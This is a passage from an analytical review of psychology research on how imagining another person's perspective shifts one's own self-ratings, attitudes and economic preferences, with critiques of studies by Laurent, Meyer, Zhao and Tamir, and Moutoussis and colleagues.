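If k is 0.1 and the exercise also lowers his rating of the target to 5, his self-rating rises to 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.3. The gap between the two ratings shrinks from 4 points to 2.7, because his rating of the target fell by 1 point and his self-rating rose by 0.3. He now sees himself as closer to the stereotype and the target as further from it.

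The example also shows that self-projection can weaken absorption. If he had kept rating the target 6, his own rating would have risen to 2.4. The milder the target seems, the less aggression there is to absorb. This assumes that people absorb the traits they now see in the target. If they instead absorb the stereotype, which they can know without believing, a kinder view of the target would make no difference.

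(As in the earlier experiments on stereotyping, the milder judgments of others need not come from projection.)

### Imagining a researcher

Laurent and Myers (2011), in *I know you're me, but who am I?*, considered the existing evidence for absorption evocative but inconclusive. In one of their two studies, participants took the perspective of a researcher and then rated themselves on attributes and beliefs associated with researchers. In the other, they took the perspective of a racist and then reported their attitudes toward African Americans. In both studies, perspective-taking affected overlap with the target, and overlap mediated changes in self-ratings or reported attitudes.

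Overlap also mediated how much participants valued the target, measured by their ratings of the researcher on positive attributes and by how much they liked the racist. This is consistent with the finding of Galinsky, Wang and Ku, who tested liking as a possible cause of the change in behaviour, whereas Laurent and Myers treated it as a second result of the same overlap.

A mediated effect can exist even when perspective-takers, on average, end up no different from anybody else. Suppose that imagining a racist raises overlap by 0.5 points, and each point of overlap goes with 0.4 points more prejudice. The increase in overlap then adds 0.2 points of prejudice. If the exercise also disgusts people, and the disgust lowers their prejudice by 0.2 points, the total effect is zero even though prejudice still rises through overlap.

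The order of events is also uncertain. A student who imagines a researcher and then comes to think of herself as analytical has good reason to report more overlap with him. The overlap would then be a result of absorption, although the analysis treats it as the cause.

### Racist attitudes

Intelligence and a slow walk are harmless things to pick up from someone, but Galinsky, Ku and Wang had warned in 2005 that perspective-takers might also come to share a target's objectionable attitudes. Laurent tested this in his dissertation with three experiments on racism.

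In his first study, 102 undergraduates at the University of Oregon wrote about a day in someone's life. One group wrote about a stranger's day as if they were him, a second wrote about his day in the third person, and a third wrote about a day of their own. Students in the first two groups picked a number from 1 to 20, and the experimenter handed them the matching envelope. Every envelope contained the same photograph, of a white man with a shaved head and a T-shirt that read "WHITE PRIDE". The third group saw the photograph only after writing.

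Every essay had to include the same three scenes. In one, the writer or the man walks up to a Black clerk in a hardware shop, finds the clerk busy with a Black customer, and leaves without getting directions. In another, he joins restaurant workers who are laughing about their Black manager and discussing affirmative action, then leaves a large tip. In the last, he goes for an evening walk with a book and reads on a bench.

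The experimenter then asked each student to sit in one of seven chairs in a row. A backpack lay on the end chair, and she mentioned that it belonged to a Black participant who would be right back. She noted how far from the backpack the student sat. The students also took two Implicit Association Tests and filled in several questionnaires about race. Laurent left the one Black student out of the analysis.

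Taking the man's perspective had no overall effect on any measure of racial attitudes. The students' essays show that they did engage with the task.

| | Wrote as the man | Wrote about the man | Wrote about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist content of essay (standardised) | 0.70 | 0.11 | −0.82 |
| References to race | 3.81 | 3.67 | 1.86 |
| Later reported any merging with him | 13 of 35 | 17 of 32 | 23 of 34 |

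Students who wrote as the man mentioned race about as often as those who wrote about him, but they portrayed him as considerably more racist. Laurent suggests that some of them may have been punishing him for his views. The students who wrote as him were also the least likely to report any merging with him afterwards. Laurent measured merging by how much students felt they overlapped with the man and how far they would call the two of them "we". It was low in every group, averaging 1.58 on a scale from 1 to 7. Most of these students seem to have become the man only in imagination, like Adam Smith's sympathiser.

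The students' explanations of what happened in the essays support the same conclusion. People tend to explain their own actions differently from other people's, and students who had written as the man still explained his actions as an observer would. Only 15% of the background causes they cited lay in the situation, compared with 43% among students who had written about themselves. Among those who had written about the man, it was 26%, which was not reliably different from either.

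Among students who had written as the man, those who felt at least slightly merged with him scored higher on explicit racism (a correlation of 0.38). Laurent measured attitudes only after the essay, so this could reflect either absorption in a minority of students or attitudes they already held. A student who already disliked Black people had more in common with the man, and so more reason to feel merged with him. The correlations in the other two groups were lower (0.15 and 0.17), but not reliably so.

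Laurent also found that students' scores on one of the Implicit Association Tests depended on how much they personally cared about not being prejudiced. The test paired Black and white names with stereotypes such as "hostile" and "successful", and higher scores mean more stereotyping.

| Personal motivation to avoid prejudice | Wrote as the man | Wrote about the man | Wrote about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
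| Low | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| High | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.36 |

If absorption were at work, we would expect the reverse, because the students who cared least about avoiding prejudice should have resisted the man's views least. Laurent proposes that the students most motivated to avoid prejudice tried to suppress the man's thoughts and so kept them active, as happened to the students whom Galinsky and Moskowitz told to avoid stereotypes of the elderly. But suppression explains only the high score in the bottom row, not why unconcerned students who had written as a white supremacist showed almost no stereotyping. Laurent ran similar tests on all his measures of racial attitudes and only this one reached significance, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone builds on it.

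The absence of an overall effect is only weak evidence that people never absorb such attitudes. With about 34 students per group, comparing two groups has only about an even chance of detecting a true difference of half a standard deviation. Questionnaire scores had little room to fall, since most students firmly rejected racist statements whatever they had written. The comparison groups had also written about race, which may have brought stereotypes to everyone's mind. Some students told Laurent they had not expected to meet another participant, so the choice of chair may have had nothing to do with race.

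In Laurent's second study, another 101 participants read about a woman who was generally likeable but held subtly racist attitudes. Perspective-taking again had no overall effect, so dislike of the target cannot be the only obstacle, though some participants may have missed her racism, which Laurent had deliberately made subtle. Among participants who took her perspective, those who worried more about what others would think of their prejudice scored higher on explicit racism.

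The result changed in the third study, where Laurent reused the man in the photograph but added information about how he had come to hold his views. Participants who had this information and took his perspective scored higher on explicit racism. Merging with the man, rather than greater regard for him, mediated the increase. Laurent concludes that people who take a racist's perspective often reject his attitudes, and adopt them only when they have some explanation for why he holds them.

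The reasons may have worked in at least two ways. They may have made the man comprehensible enough for people to identify with him, as Laurent's mediation result suggests. Or people may have talked themselves into his views, because arguing a position in the first person requires looking for points in its favour. A participant persuaded this way would hold the man's opinion without having taken on anything else about him. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving participants the same reasons without attributing them to anyone, and asking them to defend the view in their own voice.

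Participants in the 2008 studies, by contrast, accepted unflattering traits without being given any reasons, so the fact that racism is undesirable cannot by itself explain the resistance. Perhaps people resist what they consider morally wrong more than what is merely unflattering. A student may not much mind feeling a little less clever, but she is likely to notice and object when she finds herself thinking like a white supremacist.

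### The person or the group

Most of what participants absorbed in these experiments was typical of a group rather than specific to an individual. Galinsky, Wang and Ku measured stereotypic traits, so their results show people moving toward the stereotype of a professor or a cheerleader. The researcher Laurent and Myers used represented a profession, and they measured attributes associated with it. Even in Laurent's third study, where the man had a history of his own, participants adopted attitudes that could have been guessed from his T-shirt.

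This partly reflects what participants knew about the person they imagined. When people know only that someone is a cheerleader, any trait they take from her has to come from the stereotype or their own invention. It also reflects what the researchers chose to measure. If a participant imagined a professor as lonely and came away feeling lonelier herself, a questionnaire about intelligence would not detect it.

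To find out whether people absorb an individual's traits, researchers could use a target who contradicts the stereotype. Suppose a student rates her own outgoingness 4 out of 7, expects cheerleaders to be a 6, and reads an interview with a cheerleader whom she rates 2. She then imagines being this cheerleader and rates herself again. A new rating of 4.5 would mean she had moved toward the stereotype, while 3.5 would mean she had moved toward the individual. If the cheerleader were typical, absorbing either the stereotype or the individual's traits would raise the student's rating, so researchers could not tell which she had absorbed.

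## Meyer, Zhao and Tamir, 2019: self-ratings that move toward the person simulated

Most of the experiments with professors, cheerleaders and racists compared people who had imagined someone with people who had not, and participants usually absorbed something typical of a group. In *Simulating Other People Changes the Self*, Meyer, Zhao and Tamir had participants rate themselves, then a particular person, then themselves again. Across eight studies, the second self-ratings were closer to the ratings of that person than the first had been. The researchers call this simulation-induced malleability. They use "simulation" much as Goldman does, to mean using one's own mind as a stand-in for someone else's.

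### One memory, rated three times

In the first study, 185 people recruited online recalled 42 events from their own lives, half good and half bad, and marked on a slider how each had made them feel. The slider showed no numbers, which made answers hard to memorise. Participants also named a friend who resembled them in personality, tastes and values. They marked how this friend would feel in 14 of the events and how the average American would feel in another 14, and rated no one else's feelings for the last 14. Then they recalled all 42 events again and rated their own feelings a second time.

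As in the boldness example, the measure is the drop in distance between self and target. If a woman rates the day she was promoted at 80, how her friend would feel about a promotion at 60, and then her own feelings again at 76, the distance falls from 20 to 16. Her score is 4, a fifth of the original distance. The researchers averaged the distances over all the memories paired with the same target.

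Participants' average distance to the friend fell by about 18%, from 11.34 to 9.34, and their distance to the average American fell by about 4%, from 22.89 to 21.97.

Self-ratings also change for no particular reason, so the researchers measured the size of the changes regardless of direction. Ratings moved by an average of 4.00 points for memories paired with the friend, 2.90 for those paired with the average American, and 2.97 for those paired with nobody. Imagining the average American therefore made the changes lean slightly in one direction but did not make them larger.

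### Friends, a newsreader and a skyscraper

The difference between the friend and the average American might arise because only the friend is a specific person. In the next study, 180 people rated themselves on personality traits such as "charming" and "unreliable". Their targets were a similar friend and Walter Cronkite, a former American television newsreader, whose photograph and description they saw first. Another 201 people rated physical traits such as "clean" and "symmetrical" for themselves, a friend and the Empire State Building, which the researchers chose to be as unlike a participant as possible.

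A later study tested whether people shift their self-ratings toward others because they want to feel connected to them. The 401 participants named two people unlike themselves, one they liked and one they disliked, and did the memory task for both. The table gives the average distances in all four studies.

| What participants rated | Target | Distance before | Distance after | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
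| Memories | Similar friend | 11.34 | 9.34 | 2.00 |
| Memories | Average American | 22.89 | 21.97 | 0.92 |
| Personality | Similar friend | 15.78 | 13.85 | 1.93 |
| Personality | Walter Cronkite | 19.33 | 18.21 | 1.12 |
| Physical traits | Similar friend | 21.73 | 19.52 | 2.21 |
| Physical traits | Empire State Building | 34.92 | 33.98 | 0.94 |
| Memories | Liked person | 14.01 | 12.30 | 1.71 |
| Memories | Disliked person | 20.10 | 19.16 | 0.94 |

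Participants' self-ratings moved further toward the person they liked than toward the one they disliked, and the shift was larger among those who liked a target more or wanted more contact with them. This fits Galinsky, Ku and Wang's idea that absorption helps people form bonds. But participants also felt much more similar to the liked person (54 out of 100) than to the disliked one (16), although the researchers had asked them to choose two people unlike themselves. The study therefore can't separate the effect of liking from that of similarity.

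### After a day, and in people's own words

Two studies repeated the first one but waited a day before collecting the second self-ratings. In one, only 136 of 310 people came back, and the average distance between their self-ratings and the two targets had fallen from 13.71 to 12.99. In the other, 256 of 321 came back. The paper reports that their self-ratings had also moved closer to the targets, but the printed averages show the reverse (11.63 before and 12.27 after), presumably because someone swapped the two.

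In the language study, 177 people wrote about four memories, such as a time they felt rejected, and gave each a short label. They wrote about a friend and the average American having similar experiences, and then described their own memories again. Meyer and colleagues compared the texts with latent semantic analysis, which represents each text as a list of numbers, or vector, based on its words and measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. On a scale from −1 to 1, the similarity between people's own stories and their stories about the other people rose from 0.16 for the first descriptions to 0.18 for the second.

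This is useful because nobody can match a friend's story by remembering where they put a slider. But the second telling of a memory may be more general than the first. A man who has already described his break-up in detail may leave out the restaurant and the rain the second time. His account will then read more like a story about an imaginary break-up, no matter who that story is about.

### How projection could open the way to absorption

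The proposed mechanism comes from research on false memories. In a classic experiment, people watched a film of a car driving through a red light and then heard someone mention the yellow light. Many later remembered seeing a yellow light. Memories seem particularly open to such changes just after people have recalled them. In another experiment, people learned two lists of words. If the researchers reminded them of the first list before teaching them the second, they later misremembered words from the second list as part of the first.

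Meyer and colleagues think that imagining another person can have the same effect. A woman who wonders how her friend Claire would take being left by a partner may start by recalling how embarrassed she was when it happened to her, while also considering that Claire is thick-skinned. Her memory is now open to change, and some of Claire's toughness gets into it, so she later remembers being less embarrassed. On this account, the use of self-knowledge that begins projection also makes absorption possible.

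People remember information about themselves unusually well, and even patients with severe amnesia can often describe their own character accurately. If self-knowledge were as well protected as this suggests, imagining Claire should not change it. The researchers therefore regarded the personality ratings as a harder test than the memories.

The mechanism has a consequence that the paper does not mention. In the opera example, a person's guess about a target was wS + (1 − w)G, where S is her own answer, G is everything else she has to go on, and w is the weight she gives herself. If she then moves a fraction k of the way toward her guess, her own answer changes by

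k(1 − w)(G − S).

The mechanism implies that k grows with w, because people who use more self-knowledge expose more of it to change. But a larger w also makes the guess more like the self, which leaves less to absorb. If k is simply proportional to w, the shift is proportional to w(1 − w), which is 0.16 when w is 0.2 or 0.8 and 0.25 when w is 0.5. Someone who assumes that Claire is exactly like her will use a lot of self-knowledge but absorb nothing from Claire. People should therefore absorb most from those they see as fairly similar to themselves.

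The experiments have trouble isolating the first step of the mechanism. Participants rated themselves on every item before imagining anyone, so their self-knowledge was fresh whoever the target was. The researchers acknowledge that they never measured how much self-knowledge people used while imagining the target. They used similarity as a stand-in, since people project more onto those who seem like them. In the discussion, they count six studies in which similarity affected the shift, but the results show such a difference in only four, including the one that compared liked and disliked people. The two 24-hour studies and the language study showed no difference, and the remaining study had only one target.

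### Synonyms, translations and older adults

Rubin-McGregor, Zhao and Tamir (2022), in *Simulation induces durable, extensive changes to self-knowledge*, tested how long the shift lasts and how far it spreads. Three of their six studies used the memory task, with no delay or a delay of one or two days. In the other three, participants rated a friend on the same traits they had rated for themselves or on traits related in meaning. A participant might rate herself on "kind", her friend on "compassionate", and herself on "kind" again. Bilingual participants might rate themselves on "beautiful" and the friend on "hermoso".

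| Task | Distance before | Distance after | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memories, no delay | 12.65 | 10.93 | 1.72 |
| Memories, after 24 hours | 13.24 | 12.59 | 0.65 |
| Memories, after 48 hours | 12.79 | 12.49 | 0.30 |
| Same trait | 15.72 | 14.21 | 1.51 |
| Synonym | 19.41 | 17.94 | 1.47 |
| Trait very close in meaning | 22.90 | 21.57 | 1.33 |
| Trait moderately close in meaning | 22.99 | 21.55 | 1.44 |
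| Unrelated physical trait | 36.25 | 36.22 | 0.03 |
| Same trait, same language | 18.18 | 16.06 | 2.12 |
| Same trait, other language | 20.61 | 18.20 | 2.41 |

Rubin-McGregor and colleagues wanted to know whether imagining someone changes stored self-knowledge or only the part of it that is active at the moment. People think of themselves differently at work and at home, and such a temporary change should be gone two days later. The researchers take the shift that remained after 48 hours as evidence of a lasting change. However, less than a fifth of the original shift was left by then, and it was not statistically significant for either target on its own. The researchers point out that false memories, by contrast, can last for months or years. They tested the delays only with memories, so these studies do not show whether people who come to see themselves as kinder still do so the next day.

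The unrelated traits provide a control that the 2019 studies lacked. Participants rated themselves on "funny" and the friend on a trait such as "clean-shaven", and their self-ratings did not move toward the friend's. If people preferred the middle of the slider the second time, their self-ratings should have moved toward the friend's here too. The control also makes it unlikely that people set the slider close to any mark they have recently made.

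Synonyms worked as well as identical words, which is a little surprising. The researchers explain the spread by supposing that thinking about one trait activates others close to it in meaning, as "cake" brings "sugar" to mind. Such activation would presumably weaken as it spreads. Perhaps "kind" and "compassionate" are the same idea for most people, so the activation did not have to spread from one to the other.

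Similarity did not matter in the memory studies. In the one without a delay, participants felt far more similar to their friend than to the average American (80 versus 34 out of 100), yet they moved 1.69 points toward the friend and 1.74 toward the average American. The researchers suspect this happened because most participants lived outside the United States and may have felt closer to the target than Americans would. Their data do not support this, because participants felt less similar to the average American than those in the first 2019 study had (34 versus 50) and about as similar to their friends as those participants had.

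A better clue is that participants expected the two targets to feel much the same. Their own ratings began 12.01 points from the friend's and 13.29 from the average American's, whereas in the first 2019 study they had been twice as far from the average American's as from the friend's. Meyer and colleagues had already suggested that similarity cannot matter much when the targets hardly differ. But if feeling similar to a friend makes people use more self-knowledge, as in the proposed mechanism, the friend should still have had more influence than the average American.

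*Simulation Requires Activation of Self-Knowledge to Change Self-Concept* (Schneider, Rubin-McGregor and colleagues, 2024) reports four follow-up studies. In the first two, people's self-concepts changed more when they simulated people similar to themselves. In the third, the changes again spread to traits close in meaning to those they had considered. In the fourth, the self-concepts of older adults, who are less likely to draw on self-knowledge when they imagine others, changed less.

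The mechanism predicts all of these results, but they don't fully support the title's claim. People who change more when they use more self-knowledge might still change somewhat when they use none. Older adults also differ from younger ones in other ways. A seventy-year-old, for example, may give steadier answers because she has had fifty more years than a student to find out whether she is patient.

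### A flaw in the test of anchoring

The simplest rival explanation is that participants anchor on the rating they gave the target. A participant who has just rated her friend at 60 for good news may roughly remember that rating and place herself a little closer to it, without any change in her memories of her own life.

Meyer and colleagues tested whether anchoring could explain the effect. They had 168 people rate 28 of their own experiences and then read about a stranger, supposedly an earlier participant. For half the experiences, participants judged how the stranger would feel. For the other half, they only had to click on an answer that the stranger had supposedly given. They then rated their own experiences again. If anchoring explained the effect, these second self-ratings should have moved toward the stranger's ratings in both conditions. The average distance between self-ratings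 and the stranger's ratings fell from 10.46 to 8.91 when participants had judged the stranger's feelings themselves, but rose from 10.46 to 11.53 when the experimenters had supplied the answer. The researchers conclude that anchoring is not enough and that people have to do the simulating themselves.

The rise probably has a duller explanation, which the paper does not consider. To make the two halves comparable, the researchers created each supplied answer by taking the participant's own first rating and adding or subtracting a gap from one of the other trials. Call this gap g, and suppose that the participant's second self-rating differs from the first by some random amount e that has nothing to do with the stranger. The new distance is |e − g| if the researchers added the gap and |e + g| if they subtracted it. Since they chose between the two at random, the average is

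(|e − g| + |e + g|) / 2,

which always equals the larger of |e| and g. It can be greater than the original gap but never smaller.

For example, if a participant changes her self-rating by 6 points for no reason, a gap of 2 becomes either 4 or 8, which averages 6. A gap of 10 becomes either 4 or 16, which still averages 10. Random changes therefore raise the overall average, because they widen small gaps on average and leave the average of large gaps unchanged. In the first study, unpaired memories moved by 2.97 points on average. If a third of the gaps in this study were zero and the rest were large, changes of that size would widen the average gap by 0.99 points, compared with the observed rise of 1.07.

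This problem does not affect the trials on which participants judged the stranger themselves, because they did not make those judgments by adding a fixed amount to their first answer. Ordinary noise should therefore affect the distances before and after about equally. The fall from 10.46 to 8.91 stands, and it agrees with the other studies. The contrast with the supplied answers is much less informative than it looks, because noise could have hidden a real one-point shift toward those answers. The researchers could have avoided this by supplying answers that did not depend on the participant's first rating, such as those of an earlier participant.

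(The paper adds that self-ratings changed more overall when the experimenters supplied the answer. But the averages it gives for this, 11.53 and 8.91, are the same as the two final distances, so they are probably a copying error.)

### Other people's responses mistaken for one's own

The supplied answers matter because another theory predicts they should influence people too. Smith and Mackie (2016), in *Representation and Incorporation of Close Others' Responses*, propose that people constantly represent how others see, judge and feel about things, whether they observe these responses or imagine them. On this account, people store these representations in much the same form as their own responses. Someone deciding how she feels about a film may draw on her brother's dislike of it without noticing that the dislike is his.

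In one experiment they describe, participants learned good or bad things about unfamiliar Pokémon characters and then overheard a child who knew nothing about the characters say the opposite. The child's remarks still affected an indirect measure of the participants' attitudes. People had no reason to trust the child, but an association between a character and a bad feeling does not reliably indicate whose feeling it was.

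On this theory, the order of the questions largely determines whether researchers find projection or absorption. People will tend to project when they guess someone else's response just after thinking about their own, and to absorb when they are asked about themselves just after thinking about the other person. The three ratings in the 2019 procedure include both orders, so the same participant could project when she rates her friend and absorb when she rates herself again.

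Smith and Mackie, like Meyer and colleagues, expect people to take on more from those they feel close to, and neither group thinks people need a motive to do so. But Meyer and colleagues' overwriting account says people must first retrieve something about themselves, which the new information then changes. Smith and Mackie require only that people have the other person's response in mind when they produce their own, and they may have simply observed that response. If supplied answers had no influence, that would count against Smith and Mackie's account, but the anchoring study can't establish this.

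The theories also make different predictions about targets who seem very similar to oneself. In Smith and Mackie's account, imagining that a like-minded person shares one's reaction generally makes the reaction stronger. If a woman rated her feelings about a party at 70 and thinks her friend would have said 68, her rating should rise, away from her friend's, whereas Meyer and colleagues predict that it should fall toward 68. The narrowing gaps favour Meyer and colleagues, although an average over many memories could hide some cases in which the rating moved away from the other person's.

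A response that is merely in mind should soon stop having any effect, so the rapid fading looks more like Smith and Mackie's process than like a rewritten memory. But Smith and Mackie also cite false memories as examples of people losing track of where information came from, and false memories can last. A small effect after two days is therefore compatible with either theory.

### Simulating a skyscraper

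The Empire State Building has no mind, so participants could not use their own as a stand-in for it. Meyer and colleagues were surprised that self-ratings still moved toward the building. They suggest that the first round of ratings had left participants thinking about themselves, so that they used self-knowledge to rate a building when they normally would not. That is possible, but it would mean that the questionnaire, rather than the simulation, brought self-knowledge to mind.

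The drops in the first table suggest that some of the shift may have nothing to do with imagining a mind. Participants moved 0.92 points toward the average American, 1.12 toward Cronkite, 0.94 toward a person they disliked and 0.94 toward the building. The studies used different questions, so the similarity may be a coincidence. If it isn't, roughly one point of the shift may come from something other than simulation, such as anchoring on the meaning of a word. A participant who has just considered how clean a building is may have a slightly different idea of what "clean" means when she rates herself again. Simulation would then be needed to explain only the additional point for friends and people the participants liked, and the 2022 memory studies did not find that additional effect.

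Projection could produce that additional point. Suppose a man first rates his promotion 80. While considering how a friend would feel about one, he thinks about his own again, remembers the longer hours, and decides that 70 is more accurate. He expects the friend to feel as he does, so he rates the friend 70, then rates himself 70. The distance falls from 10 to 0, which looks like complete absorption, but the friend's rating followed his own. This should happen more often with similar friends, because people project onto them more. The three ratings therefore cannot establish that the target caused the change in the self-rating.

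Researchers could test how much this matters by having a group of participants rate themselves twice before rating the friend. Rating the friend could not then have influenced either self-rating. If the second self-rating were still closer than the first to their rating of the friend, the difference would have to come from revised opinions of themselves or from more careful answers the second time. Researchers could subtract that difference from the usual drop, and whatever remained would be better evidence of absorption.

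Participants might also have changed their answers to suit the researchers. Few people could have done this deliberately, because the several dozen items came in random order and the slider had no numbers, and nobody would guess that they were expected to become more like a building. The explanation is more plausible for the friend, because participants had just told the researchers that this person shared their personality and values, which gave them some reason to make their answers consistent.

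### Small shifts from one research group

Self-ratings generally moved by about two points on a hundred-point scale. Rubin-McGregor and colleagues call this a comfort to anyone who hopes to remain the same person, but they add that people think about others all day and that small changes might accumulate. The fading limits how far this could go. In their memory studies, each day's wait left roughly 40% of the shift. If someone imagined the same friend every day and gained 1.72 points each time, the total would level off at about

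1.72 / (1 − 0.4) = 2.9 points.

This assumes that repeated shifts add up and fade at a constant rate, which nobody has tested. Living with someone for years may well have larger effects, but couples who live together also talk, argue and share daily routines, so any resemblance between them would be weak evidence about the effects of imagination.

It is also unclear whether the shifts affect what people do. Young (2019) noted that this was unknown in a summary of the original studies, *Simply imagining other people can change our own sense of self*. The later studies, like the original ones, measured self-ratings.

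Tamir is an author of all three papers that report simulation-induced malleability, and no independent laboratory seems to have published a replication. Her group has found the basic result many times, preregistered hypotheses in several studies, and made data public, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke. Repetition by the same group does less to rule out a problem in the procedure, because any flaw would carry over to each new study.

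The closest outside evidence concerns emotions. In *Self-Regulation Via Neural Simulation*, Gilead, Boccagno and colleagues (2016) had people respond to events by simulating how others would respond. Their behaviour and brain activity showed negative feeling that resembled what they presumed the other person would feel. People can evidently take on something of a person while imagining them, but the study measured feelings during the exercise, so it does not show absorption.

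## Preference-learning experiments that measure both directions

Meyer and colleagues let participants decide what their friend was like, so a self-rating that moved toward the friend may have moved toward something the participant had made up. Researchers who study economic preferences avoid this problem by setting the other person's preferences themselves. Participants first make a series of choices, such as whether to take a little money now or more later. They then predict a partner's choices between similar options and learn after each prediction whether they were right. Finally, they choose for themselves again. The partner is usually a computer program that chooses according to preferences the experimenter has set at a known distance from the participant's.

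One session can measure both projection and absorption. Participants' early predictions, made before they have learned much from feedback, show how far they expect the partner to choose as they would, which is projection. If their own choices are closer to the partner's in the last round than in the first, they have absorbed some of the partner's preferences. Both measures concern preferences, not trait self-ratings, so someone could become more patient with money without thinking of herself as a patient person.

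### Uncertainty about oneself and about the partner

Suppose a woman's patience is 2 on some scale and her partner's choices average 6. If she uses her own patience as her first guess about her partner's (her prior) and gives it the same weight as the choices she has seen, she estimates her partner's patience at 4. If her own patience then moves a tenth of the way toward that estimate, it becomes 2.2.

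The size of each step depends on how sure she is of herself and of the partner. Moutoussis, Dolan and Dayan (2016), in *How People Use Social Information to Find out What to Want*, derive both steps from the same three variances. Let σ_s² be her uncertainty about her own taste, σ_o² the uncertainty that the partner's choices leave about the partner's taste, and σ_d² the amount by which she expects two such people to differ. She shifts her estimate of the partner from 6 toward her own taste by the fraction

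σ_o² / (σ_s² + σ_d² + σ_o²),

and her own taste moves toward 6 by the fraction

σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_d² + σ_o²).

When σ_s², σ_d² and σ_o² are 1, 9 and 10, the fractions are a half and a twentieth, which gives 4 and 2.2 again. (A twentieth of the way to 6 is the same distance as a tenth of the way to 4.) The other rows of the table change one variance at a time.

| Situation | σ_s² | σ_d² | σ_o² | Estimate of partner | Her new preference |
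|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 1 | 9 | 10 | 4.00 | 2.20 |
| She sees many more of the partner's choices | 1 | 9 | 1 | 5.64 | 2.36 |
| She is less sure of her own taste | 4 | 9 | 10 | 4.26 | 2.70 |
| The partner seems more like her | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

Projection and absorption need not rise and fall together. As a participant learns more about the partner, she projects less and absorbs more. Doubt about her own taste mainly increases absorption. Feeling that the partner is like her increases both.

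### Shifts in patience and in risk-taking

Economists describe patience with a discount rate, d. A reward R after a delay of t days is worth R / (1 + dt) today. Someone with a rate of 0.01 values £20 in 100 days at £10, while someone with a rate of 0.1 values it at £1.82.

Garvert, Moutoussis and colleagues (2015), in *Learning-Induced Plasticity in Medial Prefrontal Cortex Predicts Preference Malleability*, had 27 people choose between smaller, immediate payments and larger, delayed ones. After participants learned to choose for a partner with a different discount rate, their own rates moved toward the partner's, but their estimates of the partner's rate were not biased toward their own. This is absorption without projection, although participants learned the partner's preferences quickly, so an estimate based on a whole block of predictions could miss projection in the first few.

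The shift might have been only a habit of repeating the choices participants had made for the partner. Garvert and colleagues tested this by plotting the same options as dots on a graph and having another group learn which side of an invisible line each dot fell on. These participants made the same kinds of responses without working out what a delayed payment was worth to anybody, and their own discount rates did not shift. Rates did shift when participants believed they were choosing for a computer. The shift apparently requires people to value the options by another standard, but that standard need not belong to a mind. The computer result is less odd given that self-ratings had also moved toward the Empire State Building.

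In a second experiment, Garvert and colleagues scanned 27 people while they learned about a new partner. The researchers measured repetition suppression, the tendency of a brain area to respond less when the same cells have just been active. As participants learned, suppression between valuing an option for themselves and valuing it for the partner increased in the medial prefrontal cortex. People whose suppression increased more also shifted their own preferences more (correlation of 0.54).

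The conclusion that this area codes value in the same way for everyone fits Gordon's account, but he would expect the overlap to be there at the start and to shrink with each surprise. In this experiment the overlap grew during learning, and it grew more in people whose brains responded more strongly when the partner made a different choice from the one they would have made.

The scanned participants had already learned about another partner, and the two partners' discount rates lay on opposite sides of the participant's own. If a participant shifted toward the first partner and that shift wore off in the scanner, her return to her starting point would count as a shift toward the second. Part of the measured shift toward the second partner may therefore be the fading of the first shift, as happened with the self-ratings in the study by Rubin-McGregor and colleagues.

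A general drift in preferences can also look like absorption. In *Contagion of Temporal Discounting Value Preferences in Neurotypical and Autistic Adults*, two samples of non-autistic adults became more patient after learning about patient people (effect sizes 0.62 and 0.37). After learning about impulsive people, the first sample became more impulsive (0.31), but the second did not reliably do so (0.13). If people grow a little more patient during a session whoever the partner is, this drift inflates the effect of patient partners and reduces the effect of impulsive ones. Averaging the two effects roughly cancels the drift and leaves 0.47 for the first sample and 0.25 for the second.

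Suzuki and colleagues (2016) found that preferences about risk also shift. People who learned to predict another person's gambles became more or less willing to gamble themselves, depending on whom they had observed. In *Distinct patterns of social contagion under risk and ambiguity*, participants shifted more toward people whose preferences differed from their own, and cautious people influenced them more than bold ones did. The shift toward caution appeared when the odds were known but not when they were ambiguous.

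The larger shift toward dissimilar people need not contradict the studies in which self-ratings moved further toward similar friends, because a dissimilar partner can produce a larger shift while having less influence per point of difference. For example, someone who moves a tenth of the way toward a partner 4 points away shifts by 0.4, while someone who moves a fifth of the way toward a partner 1 point away shifts by only 0.2.

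### Learning one's own tastes from other people

Dawes argued that one's own answer is evidence about other people, and Moutoussis and colleagues argue that other people's answers are evidence about oneself. A sixteen-year-old who has never had to wait a year for £100 may not know how much he would mind. If people like him find the wait easy, he probably would too, so it is reasonable for him to become more willing to wait.

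The argument only works if people are unsure of their own tastes. People do choose inconsistently, but they might know what they want and occasionally slip. If so, they would have nothing to learn from a partner's choices. Moutoussis and colleagues compared the two explanations in 738 people aged 14 to 24. For 64% of them, a model in which people act on a slightly different taste each time fitted better than the slip model. The margin was small. A typical participant's sixty choices were only about 1.6 times as probable under the varying-taste model as under the slip model.

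The participants then learned about a partner who discounted the future about ten times as steeply as they did, or a tenth as steeply. The vast majority shifted toward the partner's discount rate but did not go past it. As the formulas predict, people shifted more if they were less sure of their own preferences (a partial correlation of 0.61) and less if they expected to differ from the partner (−0.56).

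These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers estimated both kinds of uncertainty from all of a participant's choices, including those in the last round, so anyone who shifted a lot was likely to score high on the first kind and low on the second. Inconsistency in the first round alone would be a fairer predictor. The researchers also placed two thirds of the partners on the same side of the participant as the population average, so ordinary drift back toward the average would look like absorption more often than not.

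Even if it is rational to shift, people may shift too much. The fitted model implies that participants treated the partner as a member of a group whose tastes had a standard deviation of 1.13, but the sample's actual standard deviation was about 2.7. Someone who knows the partner's taste exactly, and whose uncertainty about their own has a standard deviation of 1, should move 28% of the way to the partner if the group's standard deviation is 1.13, but only 6% if it is 2.7. Moutoussis and colleagues suggest that the experiment itself led participants to think the partner especially relevant. That belief would justify a larger shift from the participants' point of view, although the partner was actually a program whose tastes contained no information about theirs.

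The argument also assumes there is a fact about how patient someone really is, which his choices reveal imperfectly. If his preferences are just what he is disposed to choose, then watching a patient partner has changed him without teaching him anything about himself.

### A comparison of models with and without each direction

*Self-other generalisation shapes social interaction and is disrupted in borderline personality disorder* (Barnby, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of both directions in the same people. The study compared 53 people without a psychiatric diagnosis with 50 diagnosed with borderline personality disorder, a condition marked by unstable relationships and intense emotions. The groups were similar in age, gender, education and social deprivation.

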